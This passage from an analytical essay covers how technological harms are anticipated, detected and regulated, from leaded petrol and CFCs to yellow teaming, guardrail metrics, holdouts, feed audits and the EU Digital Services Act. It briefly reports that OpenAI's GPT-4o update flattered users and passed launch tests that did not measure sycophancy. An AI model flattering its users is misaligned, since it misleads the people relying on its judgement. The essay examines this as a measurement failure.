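*Social Control of Technological Risks* therefore examines successes as well. Where industrial countries already understood how a pollutant did harm, they have often limited it reasonably well, though usually after some delay. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than he might have expected. The article cites a projection of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone.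 It acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are more closely comparable to leaded petrol, because Midgley helped to invent both at General Motors. CFCs replaced refrigerants that could burn or poison people. According to Andrews, the company had patented them by 1930, and by 1971 scientists were detecting them everywhere in the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

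| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold or patented | 1923 | 1930 |
| First serious warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Main restrictions | 1985 in the US, 2021 worldwide | International treaty in 1987 |

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer was still largely theoretical. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. According to a 2022 UN assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

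CFCs were easier to give up than leaded petrol. Only a few companies made them, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes. Consumers hardly noticed the change. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, so a country had little to gain by staying out, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for the transition. Many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, however, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

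Luck also helped. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If the industry had developed bromine compounds instead, he thought, the world could have faced a catastrophic loss of ozone by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

The ozone case shows that societies can sometimes escape the dilemma. Because governments acted on the warning, most of the predicted damage never happened. This is an example of Merton's self-defeating prediction, and such a warning can later look like a false alarm. These cases will be missing from a count of disasters, and some will be mistaken for errors in a count of failed predictions.

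We can also judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. Selling leaded petrol without any data on its safety, after experts had called it a poison, would have been reckless even if later research had found it harmless. The makers of CFCs in 1930 do not deserve the same criticism, although their product also did great damage.

Early warning is harder for social media and AI assistants than it was for either chemical. Chemists could calculate what chlorine does to ozone, but the effects of a feed or a chatbot depend on how millions of people respond to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes such harms as among the most difficult to manage, and includes the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents as an example. Researchers cannot observe how people respond until many are using the product, and by then it may already be hard to change.

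## Looking for side effects before release

People can sometimes predict some of a product's effects before it exists by looking at what similar products did. Governments, companies and researchers have developed several methods for this. Each method produces a report, a discussion or a list of concerns, so it achieves little unless somebody has the power and a reason to act on the result.

### Technology assessment for parliaments

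The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Congressional committees requested studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether to approve them. The staff gathered evidence with the help of contractors and a panel of outside experts and interest groups. Their reports gave Congress options without recommending one.

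In one of its roughly 750 reports, *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), the office examined computers that counted office workers' keystrokes and timed their telephone calls. It saw reason to believe that monitoring the speed of work contributed to stress and illness, although few researchers had separated this effect from those of bad lighting or badly designed jobs. The office had spotted a harmful proxy metric fairly early, but it could only inform Congress. Members later introduced a bill to restrict such monitoring, but it never passed.

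Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own budget, and critics complained that a study could take two years, which was too long for most bills. Some had distrusted the office since 1984, when it published a paper in which it doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield could protect the population. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

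The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now does some of this work and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Germany's parliamentary groups choose topics together, and a research institute in Karlsruhe carries out the studies. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology mostly writes short briefings, and the European Parliament has a similar body. All of them can explain a type of technology to lawmakers, but a company seldom tells them which metric it plans to optimise, and it may not examine the risks itself unless a law requires it to.

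### Working with the designers

Dutch researchers developed *constructive technology assessment* in the 1980s to lessen Collingridge's dilemma by influencing a technology while its design is still easy to change. The organisers interview developers, suppliers, customers, regulators and critics. They use the interviews to write a few scenarios in which these groups react to one another, then invite the groups to discuss the scenarios at a workshop.

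Suppose a firm is developing a food wrapper that changes colour when meat starts to spoil. In one scenario, supermarkets rely on the wrapper to keep meat on sale for longer. In another, shoppers throw away edible meat as soon as the colour starts to change. After the workshop, the firm may make the wrapper change colour earlier or later, or agree on a trial with the supermarkets. The organisers have no authority over the firm, so it may also do nothing.

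*Anticipatory governance* brings the search for side effects into the laboratory. David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University developed it in the 2000s, mainly for nanotechnology. They used scenarios, held public discussions and had social scientists work alongside engineers. In Erik Fisher's version, a social scientist spends about 12 weeks in a laboratory and regularly asks the engineers what they are deciding, what else they could choose and whom the choice might affect. The engineers can act on their answers the same day, but only on decisions they control, which seldom include how many units a company will sell or what it will reward its managers for.

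### Yellow teaming

Yellow teaming is a structured pre-release search for harms a product may cause even if it works as intended. PyTorch, an open-source project for building AI models, and the chip designer Arm trace the practice to the Consilience Project's 2024 essay on progress.

The name "yellow teaming" alludes to red teaming, in which testers act as malicious users and try to break or abuse a product. A red team testing a social media feed might try to spread a false story through fake accounts. A yellow team would assume that every account is genuine, that the feed works and that a billion people use it, and look for the harm that results. Arm describes this as asking what happens if everything goes as planned and the business grows.

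Yellow teaming revives part of what red teams used to do. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), red teams originally also challenged an organisation's assumptions before it approved a project, whereas many AI companies now use them to test what they have already built.

The Consilience Project wants developers to start looking for side effects before they have a product. They should first ask whether the problem needs a technical solution, and try to remove its cause. If that isn't enough, they should look for an existing technology whose risks people already understand. At General Motors, this would have meant seriously considering petrol blended with alcohol before selling a lead compound. For any new technology, developers should ask which other parts of the world it will affect, over what timescales, and what further effects will follow.

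Such chains of effects soon become unmanageable. If every effect has five further effects, a team that traces three steps has 155 effects to consider. If it is 80% sure of each step, it can be only about 51% sure of any effect at the end. A team therefore has to choose where to look, and five questions cover much of the ground:

- **Resources:** What does the product use up, including people's time and attention?
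- **Power:** Who will depend on it, and who will control it?
- **Behaviour:** What will people do differently once they are used to it?
- **Rivals:** How will competitors respond if it succeeds?
- **Uses:** What else does it allow people to do, including to those who never chose it?

Apple's AirTag, a small tracker for keys and luggage, illustrates the last question. *Speculation for RE*, a paper on planning software by Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo, describes how people soon used it for stalking and car theft. Apple at first gave the least protection to people who weren't its customers. iPhones automatically warned their owners about an unknown tracker nearby, but owners of Android phones had to run a scan themselves. Researchers in Darmstadt showed that automatic warnings were possible on Android too.

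Arm recommends using the answers to inform the product's design requirements and measures of success. It also suggests using an AI assistant to yellow-team a product. This takes little effort, but an assistant that tends to flatter its user may not assess that user's plans reliably.

### A feed as it looked in 2006

Suppose a yellow team had met in summer 2006, just before Facebook launched its News Feed, to examine a plan to rank posts by predicted clicks and comments. The table separates what the team could have known from what became clear only later.

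| Question | Available in 2006 | Known only in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | The feed would compete for attention, which Herbert Simon had described as scarce in 1971 | Facebook users given a chronological feed in 2020 spent about a fifth less time on the site |
| Power | Publishers would depend on a secret formula, as websites already depended on Google's | Turning on X's algorithm in 2023 shifted some users' political views |
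| Behaviour | People would write whatever ranked well, as website owners already did for search engines | Political parties said they had made their posts harsher after 2018 |
| Rivals | Competitors would copy whatever held attention, as New York newspapers had copied each other's sensational stories in the 1890s | TikTok's short videos pushed Instagram and YouTube towards shorter ones, according to the Consilience Project |
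| Uses | People already ran websites that encouraged anorexia, and some vulnerable users would click on such material | Algorithms supplied self-harm material to Molly Russell without her asking |

The team could have foreseen the general kind of harm in every row, but not how large any of the effects would be. This includes the recommendation of self-harm material, the strongest candidate for a progress trap among the effects of feeds. Andrews notes that early behavioural research on social media was inconsistent, and that only later research pointed more clearly to modest negative effects.

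The table makes foresight look easier than it was, because it leaves out fears that later evidence supported less well. In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* that people who chose their own news would hear only from those who agreed with them and become more extreme. A team in 2006 would probably have put this near the top of its list, but the 2020 election experiments gave little support to this fear. When the News Feed launched, hundreds of thousands of users protested within days, mostly over privacy.

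A list like this could have justified small changes that were easy to make, such as a limit on how high any post could score or a chronological feed that was easy to find, but hardly cancelling the feed. Facebook's managers would have had to approve the changes, and they had little reason to accept slower growth because of a harm nobody had measured. Later, even employees who had measurements often failed to persuade managers.

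### What trials of these methods measured

Designers looking for side effects may not know what has gone wrong before. In *Blip*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tested a website meant to inform them. Their software searched 42,405 articles from four technology magazines, picked out 2,616 that described harmful consequences of social media, voice assistants or virtual reality, and summarised them. The researchers checked 50 of the summaries and found that 42 were accurate.

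In the first study, nine computer scientists listed harmful consequences of technology in their own field. They thought of 6.11 on average from memory, found another 3.88 with search engines and then 7.00 more with Blip. The last figure is impressive because they had already used up their easiest ideas. But they also spent longer with Blip (10.5 minutes) than working from memory (7.5) or searching (8.2), and the study did not test a different aid, such as a checklist, for the same length of time. The researchers counted only distinct and realistic consequences, but did not rate how serious they were.

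In the second study, six doctoral students each found an average of 7.67 articles relevant to their projects in about 13 minutes. One student, who was adapting an AI model to users' preferences, read about excessive personalisation and said the team should perhaps think more about that feature. Three of the six said they would use Blip for future projects and three were neutral. Some felt that social effects were not their job. The catalogue contains only harms that somebody has already noticed and written about, which limits its use for anticipating progress traps.

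Darby and colleagues tried a workshop method on 13 people in 2022. Participants sat around a large poster with prompts about the organisation behind a technology, its users and non-users, and changes in the wider world. They had two minutes for each creative exercise, such as imagining that a trend sped up or that a past decision had been different. Five academics discussed internet search. Eight employees of a telecoms company discussed digital twins, which are computer models that exchange data with a physical object. Five of the employees returned for a second session.

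The researchers judged the workshops by the participants' engagement, creativity and satisfaction. Participants enjoyed them and produced many ideas, though the academics ran out of time to turn theirs into design requirements. When the employees discussed possible harms, such as the loss of skills, they tended "to gloss over the negatives". Darby and colleagues think the employees may have been nervous about criticising a technology their managers had already adopted. If so, the people who know a product best may be reluctant to look for its harms.

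In *Science Sparring*, which the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters developed with government ministries, outside researchers from several fields challenge early drafts of Finnish policies. *Policy Red Teaming* (Lammensalo, 2026) describes an October 2025 session on how Finland should prepare for a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that keep Europe's climate mild. The group worked out likely effects on food, infrastructure and other areas.

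Lammensalo, who organises these sessions, later thought this had been a mistake, because the group had built long causal chains on an event that nobody can predict. She writes that it would have been better to ask where Finland's plans assume a stable climate. That question leads to weaknesses worth fixing whatever happens to the currents. Companies could similarly ask which parts of a product would become dangerous if clicks stopped reflecting what users want. Lammensalo reports positive feedback from ministries and participants, but doesn't say how many people took part or compare policies with and without a session.

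None of these three projects measured whether a product or policy later did less harm. The Blip study measured the length and variety of lists, and the other two relied mainly on the opinions of participants and organisers. A longer list may even be worse if it hides one serious warning among 20 trivial ones.

Testing whether yellow teaming reduces harm would require a large study. If one product in ten causes serious harm and yellow teaming halves that rate, researchers would need more than 400 products with yellow teaming and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They might also have to follow the products for years. They could more easily check whether yellow teaming leads teams to change their designs, which it must do to reduce harm.

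### When to hold a technology back

None of these methods determines how to respond to a danger that is plausible but unproven. The *precautionary principle* is the best-known answer. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, which a group of scientists and activists drew up at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology.

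Andrews distinguishes precaution, which concerns whether to allow a technology, from risk management, which concerns how widely and under what conditions people may use it. Some critics see little difference, since both rely on the same assessments. The choice between them matters most for technologies that are hard to withdraw, because conditions imposed later may come too late.

Thalidomide is a strong argument for precaution. According to Andrews, its inventors had combined two apparently harmless compounds, and animal trials showed none of the effects that later appeared in people. In West Germany the company sold it over the counter. In the United States, a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer had to review the company's data. None was satisfied, and they delayed approval until the company withdrew its application. They could do this without predicting birth defects because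 the company had to prove its case and the regulator could refuse approval.

Supporters can also point out that false alarms seem to be rarer than critics claim. In a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of needless regulation and judged that regulation had been needless in only four. But the agency favours precaution, and a list of regulated hazards can't include useful products that companies abandoned because they expected a long delay.

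Such losses can be large. Golden Rice is a genetically modified variety that could reduce vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over roughly a decade because of the delay in introducing it. Regulation and public opposition explain only part of the delay, because breeders also had trouble with the rice's yields. Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance in such cases, because acting and waiting both carry risks and it would forbid both.

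A simple calculation can help to decide when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a product would bring benefits of $100 million a year, but might do $5 billion of damage before anyone could withdraw it. A year of testing would find the problem 60% of the time, if there is one. Ignoring the cost of the tests, and with p as the probability that the product is harmful, the delay is worthwhile if

p × 0.6 × $5,000 million > $100 million

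which means if p is above about 3.3%. If the tests would find the problem only 10% of the time, p would have to be above 20%. This is a serious difficulty for feeds and chatbots, whose effects may not show up in a small trial. And if the company could withdraw the product fast enough to limit the damage to $200 million, the original tests would be worth waiting for only if harm was more than 83% likely. The case for delay is therefore much weaker for a product that its makers can watch closely and withdraw quickly.

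## Detecting harm after release

A company can withdraw a harmful product quickly only if it notices the harm. To notice it, the company has to measure something other than the metric it optimises, and keep measuring long enough for slow effects to appear. Outsiders trying to detect the harm have to do the same without the company's records.

### Guardrails with a limit set in advance

A *guardrail metric* is a second measure that a company watches but does not optimise. The company should stop a change that makes this measure fall. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain how the music service Spotify uses guardrail metrics. In their example, a team wants people to play more music. Its guardrail is the time people spend on podcasts, because they might listen to music instead. Before the test, the team sets the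 largest drop in podcast time it will accept.

Suppose the limit is a 1% loss of podcast listening. The test estimates a loss of 0.3%, with a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points. The worst plausible loss is 0.8%, so the change passes. With a quarter as many users, the margin of error would double, the worst plausible loss would be 1.3%, and the change would fail with the same estimated loss. Because the team has to show that the loss is small, it can't get a change approved by running a test too small to detect one. The team sets the limit before the test because people who have spent months on a feature can usually find a reason to call a loss acceptable.

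A change has to pass every guardrail, so harmless changes fail more often as companies add guardrails. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has a 33% chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by making each test more sensitive. To bring the overall chance back to 80%, each of the five guardrails would need a pass rate of about 96%. This requires more users, which gives companies a reason to use fewer guardrails.

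Small losses can also add up. If a company launches 100 changes and each reduces podcast listening by 0.5%, listening falls by 39% in total, though no single change breaks the company's 1% limit. Guardrails also cover only the metrics the company chooses. In 2020 Facebook's engagement score served as a guardrail in practice, because Zuckerberg would not launch a fix for misinformation that lowered it too much. OpenAI's launch tests for the flattering GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, so there was no sycophancy limit to block the update.

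### How many answers a test needs

A company could make users' wellbeing a guardrail and measure it by survey, but it would need a great many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

people. The 1.96 limits false alarms, the 0.84 provides the 80% chance, and the 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

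| Drop in wellbeing (standard deviations) | Answers per group | Invitations per group if 2% respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 320,000 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |

Software records the clicks of everyone in a test, so 40,000 users per group are enough to detect a rise of 0.02 standard deviations in clicks. Detecting an equally large fall in wellbeing takes two million survey invitations per group, because most people don't reply. An ordinary test can therefore measure the benefit to the company precisely and miss a harm of the same size. Sending more invitations doesn't help if the people who feel worst are also the least likely to reply.

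A company should expect a ranking change to have only a small average effect on wellbeing. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and reports that ranking changes typically move wellbeing or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had kept the old one for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If half the answers came from each group, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations, so this is fairly good evidence against a larger average effect in that period.

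An average drop of 0.02 might come from a drop of 0.2 in one user out of ten. If the company knows who those users are, it needs only about 400 answers from them per group to detect the drop. It can also ask about particular experiences, as Meta has done with a recurring survey on bullying, nudity and other problems in the past seven days. In a study where Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative comparison with other people fell by 2%, while general wellbeing did not change. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers among teenagers but could hardly raise their general wellbeing. Specific questions are much more sensitive than general ones, but they detect only the harms that somebody thought to ask about.

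### What a longer comparison reveals

Most online experiments last two weeks or less, according to a survey of 13 organisations cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Some companies also keep a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for months or years. Sigerson and colleagues, who include staff from many of these companies, collected cases in which the early result was in the opposite direction to the long-term result.

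| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Users spent less time on the site | After a year, they spent more time than the control group |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | It was higher than in the holdout after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality scores from one group's ranking | Users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month | They were less active after two years |
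| Bing deliberately made search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | They gradually came back less often |

Notifications are prone to such reversals, because each one may bring a visit today and make the next one easier to ignore. Click rates are also misleading, since someone who opens an app ten times a day may click on many notifications but would have visited anyway. Meta (2022) reports that when Instagram began choosing notifications by whether they caused additional visits, instead of by click rate, it sent substantially fewer and engagement did not decline. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a trial of software that takes later behaviour into account. With the best version, people got fewer notifications, opened a larger share of them and were more likely to use the app on a given day.

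Studies of advertising usually find that a short test gets the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora over 21 months. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first months and by about 0.07% by the end, and the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, a study of a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, also found that the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise.

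In Pandora's randomised experiment, more advertising increased paid subscriptions, because some listeners paid to avoid the advertisements. Pandora could not have learnt this from its ordinary records. When Goli and colleagues applied several statistical methods to data from before or outside the random assignment, the results suggested that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google tested whether seeing more advertisements teaches users to ignore them. One group saw more advertisements than another, and then both saw the same advertisements for a final period, so that what users had learnt could be separated from the immediate effect of seeing more advertisements. If the first group still clicked less in the final period, its members must have learnt to ignore advertisements.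 Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for users and for business.

It is unclear how often a longer test would change a decision. Participants in Sigerson's workshop thought that reversals were rare and that people overestimate their frequency because the striking cases get published. At Netflix, the decisions after two weeks and two months agreed in 95% of 200 tests. At a company that runs 10,000 tests a year, a 5% disagreement rate would still mean 500 different decisions. Two months would also have been too short to see the full effect at Pandora.

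The later results in the table all measure how much people use the product. They show that treating users badly can eventually lead them to use it less, but they would not reveal a harm that keeps people coming back. To detect such a harm, a company has to use the same holdout to measure something other than usage.

Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users free of advertisements since 2013. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this group to measure how much advertisements reduce the site's value to users. In 2022 they had 53,166 users choose between sums of money and a month of Facebook. People with advertisements spent 9.4% less time on the site but valued it at $31.04 a month, compared with $31.95 for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error just about includes a 9.4% loss in value too, so even this very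 large survey does not establish whether the drop in time spent exaggerates the harm to users.

Holdouts also require engineers to maintain the old version. Many companies keep adding changes to the new one, so after a year nobody knows which change caused the difference. A holdout of scattered individuals misses effects that pass between people, as the 2020 election experiments did.

### Watching from outside

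European law gives some researchers a right to data from large platforms. The rest have to collect it themselves.

The simplest method is a *test account*, which a researcher programs to behave in a fixed way. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 such accounts on TikTok. One of them lingered on sad videos, and soon 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests. That is a good objection to claims about how many users get such a feed, but the account did show what the system can recommend to someone who behaves this way. Researchers can also run two accounts that differ in one respect to see what the system responds to, but test accounts can't show how the videos affect people.

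*Donated data* come from real users, who download their own histories and give them to researchers. In a 2024 study, Zannettou and colleagues obtained the records of 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million videos. Such records can cover years of use and include what people watched on their phones. But volunteers may not be typical users, and a history omits the videos the system could have shown instead, so it's hard to separate the algorithm's influence from the user's taste.

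A *browser extension* can record what an algorithm shows people and what they would have seen without it. Milli and colleagues used one in their Twitter audit to compare the algorithm's choices with recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. It covered the screen while it copied the algorithm's choices, so that participants would not read the tweets before rating them. An extension that reorders the feed, like the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X, can also measure how the changes affect people. Most extensions work only on a computer, though, and many people read their feeds on a phone. Companies can also object. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch ended its study of Instagram in 2021, saying that Facebook had threatened it with legal action, which Facebook denied.

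*Incident registers* collect reports of harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, takes most of its cases from the news. Aviation has long used similar registers, but aviation authorities also know the number of flights, so they can calculate the rate of reported incidents per flight. Suppose an AI register lists 10 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm in one year and 30 in the next. The risk per user may not have changed, because three times as many people may have used chatbots, or journalists may have started to look for such cases. A register can establish that a kind of harm occurs and alert other developers to it. It rarely captures harms that can't be tied to a dated event, such as a slow increase in loneliness.

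### Using survey answers in the ranking

Platforms can also use these measures to choose posts. They ask a random sample of users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. A model then learns to predict how each user would answer about each post, and the ranking system adds this prediction to the post's score. Five of the seven platforms at the 2023 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were doing this.

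In the earlier ranking example, the calm post scored 0.25 and the provoking post scored 0.49. The score could also include the predicted chance that a reader finds a post worthwhile, with a weight of 1. If that chance is 60% for the calm post and 30% for the provoking one, the totals become 0.85 and 0.79, and the calm post ranks first without any change in what readers click.

In practice the predictions are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so the model explained about 4% of the variation. Even a weak signal can improve a feed on average, because it applies to every post. When Facebook added the "worth your time" prediction to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it tested a model that predicted dislikes from signals such as people closing a post with the X in its corner.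 Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and the share of posts that users considered worth their time rose by 3.3%. These figures come from internal documents and short tests, but the falls in misinformation and inflammatory content are more convincing because neither was what the added predictions measured.

Platforms also use *quality scores*, which are the same for every reader. Paid raters or software assess whether content is, for example, spam, clickbait or, at LinkedIn, useful professional advice. The YouTube and Facebook cases in the table suggest that using such scores can benefit a platform commercially after some months. For surveys, the evidence of a commercial benefit consists of statements by platform staff, several of whom said that at least one of their survey models was linked to users staying longer.

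The wording of a survey strongly affects the answers. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people in general angry. On a five-point scale most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. A company can also try different wordings until the answers support what it wants to do. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

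### Approval across political divides

Ranking by what people say they want may show them more of what they already believe, as the Twitter audit suggested. *Bridging-based ranking* instead favours posts that people with different politics both approve of. Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections to posts, is the best-known example. It began under the name Birdwatch, and other users rate each proposed note as helpful or unhelpful. In simplified form, the system explains the ratings with the formula

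rating = h + v × w

where h is how helpful the note is to everyone, v is the rater's political position and w is the note's own slant. The system estimates all three from the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about their politics, and shows notes with a high h.

Suppose 80 raters are on the left (v = −1) and 20 are on the right (v = 1). The first note is liked by 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and the second by 60% of each group.

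| Note | Simple approval rate | h | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Second | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |

The first note would win a simple vote because more of the raters are on the left, but the bridging formula attributes much of that support to the note's slant and chooses the second.

In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that notes chosen for agreement between opposing sides scored better on helpfulness and on correcting false information. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically mixed audience were of much higher quality than those with a uniform one, with less bullying and more respectful language. Both studies looked at short comments or notes, so they are only indirect evidence about a whole feed. The method also works slowly on divisive subjects, where the two sides may never agree on a note. Content that both sides like can still be harmful,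 such as a video that promotes a dangerous diet.

### Is every added measure another proxy?

All these measures can fail the same way clicks do. If a platform ranks by predicted survey answers, people who post will learn what earns a good answer. A participant in Sigerson's workshop gave an example from inside companies. Suppose past experiments show that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. A team that wants a good result can send everyone a notification on day 7, which raises activity that day but means it no longer predicts activity at day 60.

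The objection is correct, but a second measure is still useful. A false headline raises clicks and lowers the share of readers who say the article was worth their time, so tracking both can reveal a problem that either measure alone might miss. This works as long as the same trick doesn't improve both scores. Reviewers of a flattering chatbot, for instance, rated it higher for both quality and trust, so a company that added trust ratings to its quality ratings would not have detected the problem.

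One response is to keep some measures out of the optimisation, which is how guardrails are supposed to work. This is difficult because teams optimise whatever decides whether they can launch. A change that does exactly as much damage as the limit allows typically has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so a team that tries ten such versions has a 40% chance that at least one passes. The measure stays independent only if somebody outside the team runs it, and does so too rarely for the team to keep trying versions until one passes, as with an annual survey of a long-term holdout.

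Another reply is to change the measures as their faults appear. The revisions have to keep pace with the optimisation, though, and YouTube's hardly did, with a gap of seven years. Each change also makes new results hard to compare with past ones. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a measure that predicted long-term effects for one kind of experiment may mislead for another. A company that changes its measures often can drop the ones that make it look bad, so outsiders would need to see the old figures alongside the new.

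The last reply is to rely on human judgement. Sigerson and colleagues think managers may reasonably adjust a forecast when they know how a new change differs from past ones, and the platforms in their workshop treat test results as only one input to a decision. People can notice a problem that nobody has measured, as OpenAI's testers partly did with the flattering GPT-4o. But they also misjudge, particularly when their bonuses depend on a launch. At 10,000 tests a year, managers would have to look closely at about 40 changes every working day, so they can realistically do this only for the few decisions that shape all the others, such as which metric to optimise and how much weight to give a comment.

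## Legal duties and liability

A company that detects harm with a guardrail metric or a long holdout can still keep the result to itself. Some laws require companies to look for harm and disclose it while the product is still fairly easy to change. Others make a company compensate people once they have proved that its product injured them. Early disclosure matters more for progress traps because they get harder to undo with time.

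### Europe's yearly risk assessments

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 is the most ambitious attempt to bring such harm to light early. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visit every month. As Peers (2026) explains, the European Commission decides which services these are and enforces the rules against them. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X are all on the list. Each service goes through the same cycle every year:

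1. Under Article 34, the company assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections, public health, children and people's mental wellbeing.
2. Under Article 35, it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing its ranking algorithm.
3. Under Article 37, an independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks whether it has met its duties. The company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations.
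4. It publishes the assessment and the audit. Under Article 40, researchers whom a national regulator has approved can also request internal data to study the risks.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also requires companies to carry out a risk assessment before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case under this rule against TikTok, which had launched an app in France and Spain weeks earlier without assessing the risks. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok suspended the rewards and in August made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

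The Commission did not have to prove that TikTok's rewards had made anyone addicted. It also acted while TikTok could still drop them easily, which is rare among cases in this field.

### What the assessments contain

Companies had to complete their first DSA risk assessments by the end of August 2023, but 19 services published theirs only between 22 November and 4 December 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024). The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that these assessments and audits mostly neglected the role of design, and did not specify the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions.

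EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* describes a review by the civil liberties organisation ECNL (2026) of assessments from 2023 to 2025 for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Each assessment was more than 100 pages long. ECNL judged the later ones better organised and easier to read but not meaningfully more informative.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's risk assessment for 2025 treated repeated exposure to videos on one theme, such as sadness. TikTok acknowledged that this exposure can harm wellbeing even if every video follows its rules. But it put the problem in a broad category with dangerous challenges, long hours of use and comparison with others, and rated only the category as a whole, so repeated exposure had no rating of its own. TikTok rated the category's risk medium-high before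 its safeguards and medium after them.

TikTok's main safeguard is software that avoids recommending many similar videos in a row. The company did not state how much repetition the software allows. It supported the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The repetitive videos do not break those rules, so the number of removals is not evidence about them.

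The number of videos removed has become another proxy metric. If TikTok removed twice as many banned videos, the figure would improve even if a depressed teenager still got 40 permitted videos about despair every evening. A more useful assessment, which TikTok has the records to produce, would report how many teenagers get such a feed, how long it lasts and how much the safeguard reduces their exposure.

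Regulators could ask for those figures. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, should examine the companies' assessments more critically and use outside research. As long as a company can pass with a vague document, it has little reason to measure harms that might force it to change its product.

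### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission can also use a company's internal documents to judge whether an assessment was good enough. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings about feed design.

| Date | Service | Objection | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommendations |
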